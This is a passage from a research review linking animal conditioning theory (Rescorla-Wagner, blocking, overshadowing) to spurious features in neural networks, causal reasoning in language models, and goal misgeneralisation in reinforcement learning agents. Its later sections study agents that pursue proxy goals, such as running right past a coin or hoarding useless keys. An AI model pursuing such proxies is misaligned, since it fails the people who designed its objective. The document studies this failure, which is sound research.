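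Linear models had almost no such bias. This is consistent with the 90% and 10% split between A and B, because those features were exactly redundant. When features are noisy, each one is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and a linear model trained for long enough reaches the best combination whatever their scales. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to create a bias that remained after training.

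Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie along it. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so under the rule the network relies more on the weaker predictor if it is more than 1.24 times as available. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the derivation replaces the ReLU network's behaviour with a simpler function and assumes little variation within each class.

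The same trade-off appears in images. A network classifying pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied on the circle when the circle covered more pixels, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes, networks made fewer mistakes about birds in the wrong setting when the experimenters enlarged the bird or removed parts of the background or its colour. None of these changes affected how often the background matched the bird.

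### Longer training

Whether longer training helps depends on what a network can learn from the examples where the shortcut fails. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer. The intended feature is whether two inputs are equal or different. This determines the label, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label on most examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

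They prove that the network learns the shortcut first and that its weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on exceptions. This remains true even when training lasts long enough that the network would have learned the intended feature if there had been no shortcut. The reason resembles gradient starvation. As the network becomes confident about ordinary examples, it stops learning about the intended feature from them.

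In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with more exceptions, the weights on the shortcut rose and then fell, and at around step 500 several neurons began to learn the intended feature. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, though the shortcut survived in a separate group of neurons. They also give a simplified single-neuron formula for how long the intended feature takes to overtake the shortcut. With an initial weight of 0.01, reducing the exceptions from 10% of examples to 1% makes this take nearly five times as long.

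These networks received new examples at every step, so they could not memorise the exceptions as the networks of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues could. Repeating a fixed training set may therefore help much less than collecting more data.

Even unlimited training may leave a bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on examples that form clusters, most of which share a shortcut. Each direction in the data has a number, its eigenvalue, that sets how fast the network learns it, and the shortcut directions have the largest ones. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the size of the final weight on a cluster's direction is

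π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and σ² is the variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster containing 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.66 and one containing 5% gets 0.09. These weights already minimise the average squared error, so further training cannot change them. If the examples within each cluster were identical, both weights would be 1. The bias therefore comes from noise, which makes it risky to give much weight to a rare pattern.

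### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining can change how available each feature is before training on the task begins. Hermann and colleagues repeated their Waterbirds experiments with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only its last layer. They found that pretraining helped, but changes to the background still affected the network. This network was also deeper than the one they trained from scratch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

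Larger models don't reliably depend less on spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models that link images with text and differ only in size. The larger ones were 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet on average, but 4.2% less accurate on their worst group of images in UrbanCars, a test with more than one spurious feature. Across all the models, size had a correlation of 0.68 with overall performance but only 0.05 with performance under several spurious features. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with the latter, and carefully selected data raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 25% over unfiltered data of the same size. The two-feature example would suggest this result, since more varied data contains more exceptions to the spurious pattern, while a larger network only learns differently from the same exceptions.

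*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images that contained one of 124 spurious patterns. Even the best models at the time often relied on these patterns. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning had mixed effects when models predicted students' grades without worked examples. It led some models to shift from hours of study to less relevant features, such as sleep and stress, which made their predictions worse. Other models improved or showed no clear trend. A few worked examples could also change which features a model used.

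Language models pick up accidental correlations during post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traced several of these to their source in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses come from a single set of programming exercises. The trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code, even if they have nothing to do with programming.

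In another case, about 250 training examples taught the model to correct false claims, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model also began to deny true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with different numbers of these examples. Removing them made the model deny fewer true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, while the model still rejected over 90% of false claims. These results are stronger evidence that the examples caused the denials than a correlation between the data and the behaviour would be. They also fit the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which a misleading cue loses strength once it appears without the outcome.

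Reinforcement learning after this stage did not necessarily remove what the model had learned. One set of mathematics exercises paired questions in LaTeX, a typesetting code, with answers that used a software tool. Tülu 3 had no access to the tool but wrote as if it were using it, and did so 50% more often when the experimenters added LaTeX to ordinary questions. This behaviour continued after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Murray and colleagues found similar failures in leading models from late 2025, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected the statement that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They could not trace these failures to specific training data, because the developers had not released it.

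### Where the parallel breaks

In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's salience stays the same while its associative strength changes. A network with hidden layers also changes how it represents its input, which makes the competition less equal. Suppose features A and B are again exactly redundant, with scales 3 and 1, but each now passes through two weights in sequence. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the network learns a feature faster the more it already uses it. If all the weights start at 0.1 and the steps are small, A ends with 97% of the output, compared with 90% in the linear model. If they start at 0.01, A ends with more than 99.8%. LaBonte and Muthukumar find the same kind of accelerating growth in their network. A network could therefore give almost all the associative strength to one cue, even when a rat would split it between the two.

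In a conditioning experiment, the experimenter chooses the cues, such as a light and a noise, but a neural network constructs its own features from pixels or words. It may use one that nobody thought of, such as the formal tone of a question. Designers may therefore not know which features are competing, and this makes it hard to collect examples in which one appears without the other.

Salience also depends on the architecture and the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin could lead such a network to mistake it for an elephant. For Brown and Young's maze agents, by contrast, shape usually matters more than colour. A feature that stands out to people or to one network may therefore not stand out to another network.

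Salience may be measurable before training. In a 2020 study, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images with pairs of equally predictive features. The networks usually came to represent whichever feature a linear classifier could more easily read from their activity before training.

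## Associations and causal judgements formed within a prompt

Training changes a language model's weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. The model can still learn from the text in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. The question of whether a model learns associations or causal relations therefore applies to prompts as well as to training.

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, gave six open language models a sequence in which the same two tokens (words or parts of words) kept alternating, and checked whether each model predicted the second token after the first. After enough repetitions, the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Two of them later began to lose the association, Llama 2 after about 40 repetitions and Mistral 7B after about 3,000, although the sequences were still short enough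 for the models to process.

How a network learns from a prompt depends on its training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports that networks learned better from prompts that grouped similar examples together, and attributes this advantage to the statistics of their training data.

### Attention as a learning rule

Language models use earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. In the plainest form of linear attention, the layer keeps a table of numbers, S, and updates it after each token:

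S_new = S_old + kᵀv

Here kᵀv is the table of products of every number in k with every number in v. A later token reads the table by computing qS. In Qiao's translation into conditioning terms, the key is the cue, the value is the outcome, and the table holds the associative strengths. This rule only records co-occurrences, so each pairing strengthens the link by the same amount, however well other cues already predict the outcome.

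DeltaNet, a later form of linear attention, stores an error instead:

S_new = S_old + α kᵀ(v − kS_old)

kS_old is the outcome that the present cues already predict, so the bracket is the prediction error. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with α as the whole learning rate (salience times β).

The two rules therefore differ on blocking. Suppose cue A comes with an outcome p times, and then A and B come with it together. Qiao's blocking index is 1 minus the response to B divided by the response to B in a control condition, where the earlier pairings used an unrelated cue. For plain linear attention the index is 0. For DeltaNet it is

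1 − (1 − α)^p

With α = 0.3, each pairing removes 30% of the remaining error, so after eight pairings the error is 0.7⁸, or 0.058. A and B then share this error equally, so B ends near 0.029, compared with about 0.5 in the control condition. The index is 1 − 0.058 = 0.942. With four earlier pairings it would be 0.76. The number of trials with both cues does not affect the index, because it changes B's response by the same factor in both conditions.

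The formula assumes that the keys for A and B don't overlap and that the pair's key is their sum. If the layer instead rescales the pair's key to the length of a single cue's key, blocking falls to about 0.67.

All of this follows algebraically from the update rules, but a trained network also learns its own keys, values and queries, which could strengthen or cancel the effect. Qiao therefore trained small one- and two-layer networks to recall random pairs of cues and outcomes, then gave them blocking experiments unlike anything in their training. One test presented B together with another cue that predicted a different outcome. If the network has learned little about B, its output should be close to the other cue's outcome.

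| Type of attention | Counterpart in conditioning | Blocking index without training | Blocking effect in trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | Co-occurrence | 0 | 0.017 |
| Linear with decay | Co-occurrence with fading | 0 | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet | Rescorla-Wagner rule | 0.942 | 0.103 |
| Softmax (standard) | None | 0.000 | 0.014 |

The last two columns use different measures, so the sizes of their values can't be compared, but DeltaNet still differs from the others after training. A more direct measure gave the same ordering in single-layer networks, with an index of 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.002 for plain linear attention.

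Overshadowing does not distinguish plain linear attention from DeltaNet. When one cue was three times as salient as the other, the response to it was about three times as large under both rules, because a more salient cue produces larger entries in the table with or without an error term. Overshadowing in a language model would therefore be poor evidence that it learns from prediction errors.

DeltaNet also forgets differently from animals. An animal's faded response often returns after a delay, which suggests that the original association survived, whereas DeltaNet erases the association. Qiao found almost no recovery across 60 trained networks of several types; the largest average rise was 0.29% of the original response.

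Standard softmax attention, which most well-known language models use, does not exactly match any theory of conditioning. It keeps the key and value of every earlier token and never updates a running total, so there is no step at which a prediction error could reduce learning. When a new token arrives, the layer compares its query with all the stored keys and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, so cues compete when the layer reads its memory. In the comparator hypothesis, cues also compete at the time of the test, but that hypothesis predicts blocking, which softmax attention does not show.

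Even for softmax attention, we cannot predict a trained network's behaviour from the formula alone. If a cue appears equally often with and without an outcome, an untrained softmax layer averages the two and responds half as strongly. Trained single-layer networks instead lost 99% of the response, presumably because they had learned to favour recent events.

*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) applies the Rescorla-Wagner rule more loosely to ordinary language models, treating associative strength as the probability that a model bases its answer on a particular kind of text in the prompt. This may be a useful description of behaviour, but it isn't an identity between two formulas, as Qiao's result is.

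### Judging causes from a list of cases

Large language models have many layers, so the update rule of one layer isn't enough to predict how they will judge causes. Researchers have instead given them tasks designed for people.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients. Patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, so ΔP was 0. Language models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

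| Model | Median rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 20.5% |

Ratings were no lower for invented diseases and medicines than for real ones, so knowledge of real medicines cannot fully explain them. A learner that only counted how often treatment and recovery occurred together would make this mistake, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule would settle at an associative strength of 0 for the treatment.

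Carro and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the models reproduce causal language without understanding it. They included no treatments that worked, so the experiment cannot show whether ratings rise with ΔP. They note that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and they had no human participants for comparison. People make a similar error, as they did when rating useless rays in Buehner and colleagues' experiment. A weak effect is also hard to rule out with only 20 patients, although that could not justify a median rating of 75.

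Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and 100 people per task. In one task, the models and people read about good and bad deeds by members of two communities, then chose which one to take a teammate from. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, in the same ratio. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, compared with 15% for the models on average and 12% for GPT-5.2.

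This preference isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who starts with no idea how well either community behaves should estimate a 67.9% chance of a good deed from the larger one and 66.7% from the smaller one, because more evidence moves the estimate further from 50%. A forced choice can turn this tiny difference into a near-unanimous preference. Stronger evidence of a mistake comes from a control condition in which the larger community had a worse record, with 16 good deeds to 8 bad, and GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. When both communities had the same number of deeds, the model usually chose the one with the better record, so it could use proportions, but the amount of information often outweighed them.

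In another task, people and models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly two events were connected, such as a surge of emails and a later decision about a promotion. The evidence was ambiguous, so Mai and colleagues took 4 as the neutral answer. People averaged 4.34 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55 when the decision came before the emails and rose to 6.98 when there was direct evidence of influence. The model distinguished weak evidence from strong but overestimated the connection in the ambiguous case. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed but did not close the gap with people.

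Some language models infer too many causes, and *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests their training text as a possible explanation. Writers often mark causes with phrases such as "lead to", but seldom mention that two events are unrelated. The survey also describes the opposite failure in Qwen models, which often don't infer a cause even when the evidence is sufficient. A result from one model family may therefore not hold for another.

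### Reasoning from a causal model in the prompt

A prompt can also state what causes what, so that the model only has to reason from it. The usual test has two independent causes of one effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and always produces the effect, and nothing else produces it. If the effect occurs, the probability that the first cause is present is 2/3. On learning that the second cause is present, a good reasoner lowers this to 1/2, because the second cause already explains the effect. This is called explaining away. A learner with only associations would raise the probability instead, since both causes are associated with the effect and each would bring the other to mind.

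*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 students who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. In one story, urbanisation and a low interest in religion each cause social mobility. When the effect was present, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus treated one cause as evidence against the other ("explaining away") more strongly than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro treated one cause as evidence for the other, as an associative learner would. The students also made an associative error. When they hadn't been told whether the effect occurred, they thought one cause more likely if the other was present, although the causes were independent.

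Dettki, Wu and Rehder extended the test to more than 20 models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026). They measured explaining away as the drop in the probability of one cause when the other turns out to be present instead of absent. The drop was about 0.1 for people and much larger for most models, and most models also treated the causes as independent. To check that the models weren't relying on what they knew about economics or the weather, they replaced the variable names with random strings. They also added irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers stayed nearly the same under both changes. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many other models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

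Stronger explaining away isn't always better reasoning. The stories gave no probabilities, so the questions had no single correct answer. The models usually treated the stated causes as almost sufficient and ignored other possible causes, whereas people allowed for unmentioned causes, which is often safer in real situations.

These experiments cover only common effects. For common causes, the 2025 paper describes an experiment in which Keshmirian and colleagues asked people how strongly C causes B. People gave higher ratings when C was the middle of a chain, with A causing C and C causing B, than when C was a common cause of A and B. Models showed the same pattern when their answers had enough randomness. Models also make more errors on harder tasks. *METER* (2026), a benchmark covering associations, interventions and counterfactuals, found that irrelevant text easily distracted models when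 they had to identify causes, and that on the harder questions they often departed from the text they were given.

### Choosing experiments

In the tasks so far, someone else has chosen the evidence. A learner that can intervene has a way to separate causes that would otherwise always occur together. In 2023, *Imitation versus Innovation* questioned whether language models could learn new causal relationships. Young children worked out from a few experiments of their own which blocks activated a blicket machine, while models from OpenAI and Google often failed when researchers described the same evidence to them in words.

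The same year, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argued that a system could learn how to experiment without doing any experiments in training. They trained an agent only to imitate records of an expert. In each record, the expert changed five variables one at a time to see what each affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. D never affected E in these records, but the researchers then tested the agent on systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than simpler strategies based on correlations.

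The agent learned passively, but its data contained interventions. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to reading a scientific paper, which reports experiments the reader didn't carry out. Language models' training data contains many such reports. Chinchilla, a model trained only to predict text, could also apply an experimental strategy to a kind of feature that had never mattered in the four examples in its prompt, but only if those examples included explanations or reasoning.

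Newer models can do much more. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six models a version of the blicket machine with four objects, two of which could affect it. Depending on the rule, either of these two activated the machine alone or both were needed. Participants chose their own tests and succeeded if they identified both the objects and the rule.

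| Learner | Either object is enough | Both objects are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and every other learner found the rule requiring two causes together much harder than the rule in which one cause was enough. If A activates the machine alone, one test shows that A matters, but if A and B activate it together, either one might be responsible or both might be necessary, so the learner needs more tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models, like adults, lean towards rules in which one cause is enough. Each model's 24 trials were four repeats of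 six set-ups, so small differences between models mean little.

### From causal answers to learned goals

Good answers on these tasks are weak evidence of which features a model learned to value in training. The tasks list the possible causes and include direct questions about them, so they measure what a model can infer when asked. A learned goal shows in what the model does when nobody has pointed out the alternatives. A model could correctly conclude from a written record that coins bring points and walls do not, and still head for the wall when it plays. Similarly, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a sum that it could do correctly.

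If a model's answers to a prompt show that it can tell the intended feature from the proxy, then an inability to represent the difference doesn't explain why it pursues the proxy. The prompt can also change which feature a model uses, as a few worked examples did when models predicted students' grades. That change may disappear with the next prompt, since the weights stay the same.

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues bears more directly on what agents learn in training. Agents learned to imitate an expert who always picked the odd one out from a group of objects. In training, this object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the three features were perfectly confounded. The agents also learned to predict a written explanation that mentioned only one of the features. In the test, the unusual colour, shape and texture each belonged to a different object.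 Agents trained with explanations about shape usually chose the object with the unusual shape, and the same held for colour and texture. The explanations had changed the agents' weights during training, and this determined which feature each agent followed. The agents' success in training could not have revealed which feature that would be, because they had all imitated the same expert.

Skill at causal reasoning can help an agent pursue a proxy goal as well as the intended one. In the task with five variables, a signal indicated which variable the agent should increase, and the same experiments were useful whichever variable it was.

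## Confounded goals in reinforcement learning agents

Four experiments by Langosco and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an agent can learn the wrong one of two confounded goals. The experiments used games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, so agents can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agents saw only the screen pixels and usually trained on 100,000 levels. In every game the reward was correct, and the agents earned plenty of it during training.

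### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

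An agent running to the right sometimes hits a coin by accident, and making the coin invisible shows roughly how often. The agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and 10 random seeds, which determine random choices in training such as the network's starting weights. Their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

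Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin randomly placed in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much less likely to run past the coin, and higher percentages helped more. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately, so that failures of skill were not mistaken for a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which tests a training method discussed later, checks for a wrong goal more directly by also scoring agents on the proxy goal.

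An error-correcting rule predicts this improvement, because the wall loses associative strength when the agent reaches it without reward. The exceptions may also take up more than 2% of the agent's experience, because an ordinary level ends when the agent reaches the coin, while an agent that has run past the coin can wander without reward until time runs out.

In the replication by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to produce agents that collected coins anywhere, although heading right was still a good policy in training. These agents may still run right by habit but also have learned to take any coin nearby. They would then collect most coins, because an agent running right passes most of the places where a coin could be. A high score in CoinRun therefore doesn't prove that the agent pursues only the coin.

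### The corner and the cheese

In the first maze game, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The walls were different in each maze, so the agent was not repeating a fixed series of turns.

The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was no longer a perfect proxy. However, an agent could still do well by heading for the corner and looking for the cheese once it got close. Unlike a coin in CoinRun, cheese elsewhere in the maze often isn't on the way to the corner. Varying the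 training levels helps most if the variation makes the agent's current policy fail.

Langosco and colleagues also tested their definition of goal misgeneralisation on a simplified version of this game. They generated paths on a 20 × 20 grid by simple rules, such as taking the shortest route to a chosen square, and calculated how likely each path was to come from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route. The calculation can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, but it is impractical for large environments. For the games themselves, the researchers had to propose a plausible proxy goal and check whether the behaviour fitted it.

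### Colour, shape and random seeds

In the second maze game, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape.

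Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the gem was visible to the agent more often than the line in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to whichever object it could see, and otherwise chose at random, would pick the gem 65% of the time. The 89% result still suggests a preference for the gem, but a weaker one than it first appears.

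A follow-up study used a simpler 5 × 5 maze in which both objects were always visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train more than 1,000 of them. The first 100 learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

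Computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it uses the red channel, it can still detect a yellow gem but has difficulty detecting a green line, whereas if it uses the green channel, it can detect both. An apparent preference for a colour or a shape may therefore depend on which channel the agent happened to learn from.

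Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channels therefore explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which was visible in only one channel. They still split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

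Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an animal's earlier experience affects which confounded cue it comes to rely on. A network's random starting weights could play the same role, but the seed also changed the training levels, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the weights. In CoinRun, different seeds consistently produced agents that ran to the end of the level, perhaps because running right is so much easier to learn that small differences in the starting weights don't matter.

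Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing one agent therefore may not show what another agent from the same training procedure will do.

### When a means becomes a goal

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key it has collected. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

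Temporal difference learning suggests how this can happen. Picking up a key earns no immediate reward, but in training it makes a later reward more likely. The predicted reward therefore rises when the agent picks up the key, and this positive prediction error strengthens the actions that led to the pickup. Psychologists call something that gains value in this way a conditioned reinforcer. The key's learned value was accurate in training but became inaccurate when the agent had more keys than it could use, a situation that training had not prepared it for.

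This differs from competition between two cues that appear together, because the key comes before the reward and helps produce it. The agent has learned a real causal relationship but applies it where it no longer holds.

The failure also shows a gap in the definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low". An agent that spends the rest of the episode chasing pictures of keys clearly loses reward. But an agent that only opens the last chest 100 steps late loses little, since Langosco and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999 per step reduces the reward from that chest by about 10%.

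Even a slight confusion of means with ends can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns in some environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an environment with three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward. It then returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on.

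Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, staying there earns 1 per step and completing the cycle earns about 0.21, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. The reward is wrong here, unlike in keys and chests, but an agent that came to value a means for its own sake despite a correct reward could get stuck in the same way.

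### Two proxies in one agent

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The two parts shared most of their network, including the layers that processed the image, but had separate layers on top. During training, when an action turned out better than the critic had predicted, the algorithm made the actor more likely to repeat it. After training, the actor chose actions without using the critic's estimates.

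To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of how much each pixel affected the estimates also showed at least as much weight on the end wall as on the coin.

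The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor pursuing what the critic valued most should have stopped at the wall or returned after passing through. Instead, the actor passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. It had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

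The actor and critic may have treated the wall differently because they had different tasks. In training, moving right was nearly always a good choice, so the actor had little need to represent the wall. The critic had to predict future reward, which depended on how close the agent was to the end and how many dangers remained. The wall was a good sign that the reward was near.

Later evidence supports this explanation. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained actors and critics with completely separate networks on Procgen games. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, while the critic's contained 35% more. The actor's network also contained 23% more information about which action the agent had just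 taken, while the critic's contained 48% less. These figures show that choosing actions and predicting reward favour different features, though they can't directly explain the result with the wall, because Langosco's agents shared most of their network.

Examining a critic may therefore mislead us about what an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues add that the actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the correct values. However, the permeable wall is an extreme test, because the agent had never encountered anything beyond it in training.

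### Overshadowing or habit?

The critic's behaviour in CoinRun resembles overshadowing. The coin and the wall were both present from the start of training, and the wall gained nearly all the influence over the critic. Pavlov checked that his dogs could learn about the weaker cue when it was presented alone. Agents trained with randomly placed coins provide a similar check, since they learned to collect the coin. Blocking would require the agent to learn about the wall before it encountered the coin. The maze agents in the next section, which were trained on a sequence of tasks, are closer to that design.

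The comparison is weaker for the actor, because "move right" describes a response and not a cue. Psychologists have argued about a similar difference since the 1940s. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a plus-shaped maze. A rat always starts from the north arm, for example, and finds food in the west arm. It could learn either to go to that place or to turn right. To find out which it has learned, the experimenter starts it from the south arm. A rat that has learned the place turns left, while one that has learned the response turns right, away from the food's usual location.

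The permeable wall similarly separates a place from a response, and the actor kept to its response of moving right. The comparison isn't exact, because "right" in CoinRun is a fixed direction on the screen, whereas a rat's right turn depends on which way it is facing. In the cheese maze, the agent behaved more like a place learner, since it reached the same corner through mazes that required different turns.

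Rats can learn either a place or a response. Goodman reports that they tend to rely on place after a little training and on response after a lot, although this varies with the task and the sex of the animal. They also rely more on place when there are many landmarks around the maze. In a review that largely ended the controversy, Frank Restle concluded that rats are not by nature place learners or response learners. His conclusion also fits Langosco's agents, since the same training algorithm produced a directional habit in one game and a preference for a location in another.

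Psychologists call an action habitual if it no longer depends on whether its outcome is desirable. *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) describes rats that learned to press a lever for sugar solution. After 120 rewards, rats pressed less if they had just eaten their fill of sugar, but after 360 rewards this made no difference. The rats with more training also kept pressing when pressing delayed the sugar, while those with less training cut back.

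Dezfouli and Balleine compare actor-critic learning to older stimulus-response theories of habit, because the actor repeats actions that were rewarded in the past without working out their consequences. But they think it fails as a model of habits. When pressing begins to delay the sugar, the algorithm should produce large prediction errors and quickly change the policy, but the rats with more training kept pressing. Langosco's agents persisted because their weights were fixed during the test, so they couldn't learn from missing the coin. Their persistence therefore isn't evidence that they form habits the way rats do.

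### Why acting does not remove the confound

An agent's actions are a kind of intervention, so it might seem that an agent free to experiment should discover that the coin, not the wall, brings the reward.

In CoinRun, the agent controls only its own moves, and the level generator places the coin. In every training level, reaching the end meant reaching the coin. A reward for reaching the end would therefore have given every possible path the same score as the actual reward did, so the agent could not have distinguished the two rewards however much it explored.

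Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrated this with a T-shaped maze in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). A pill at the end of the left or right arm gave the reward, and the floor was either sand or grass. They trained one agent only on levels where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. They trained another on all four combinations of floor and pill position. The table shows how often each agent went left when the pill was on the left.

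| How the pill came to be on the left | Trained on two combinations | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| The original pairing of floor and pill | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| The experimenter set its position independently of the floor | 53.6% | 99.6% |

Observation alone could not distinguish the two agents. To predict what happens under an intervention on the pill, we average over the floors as they normally occur:

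P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(goes left | floor f, pill left) × P(floor f)

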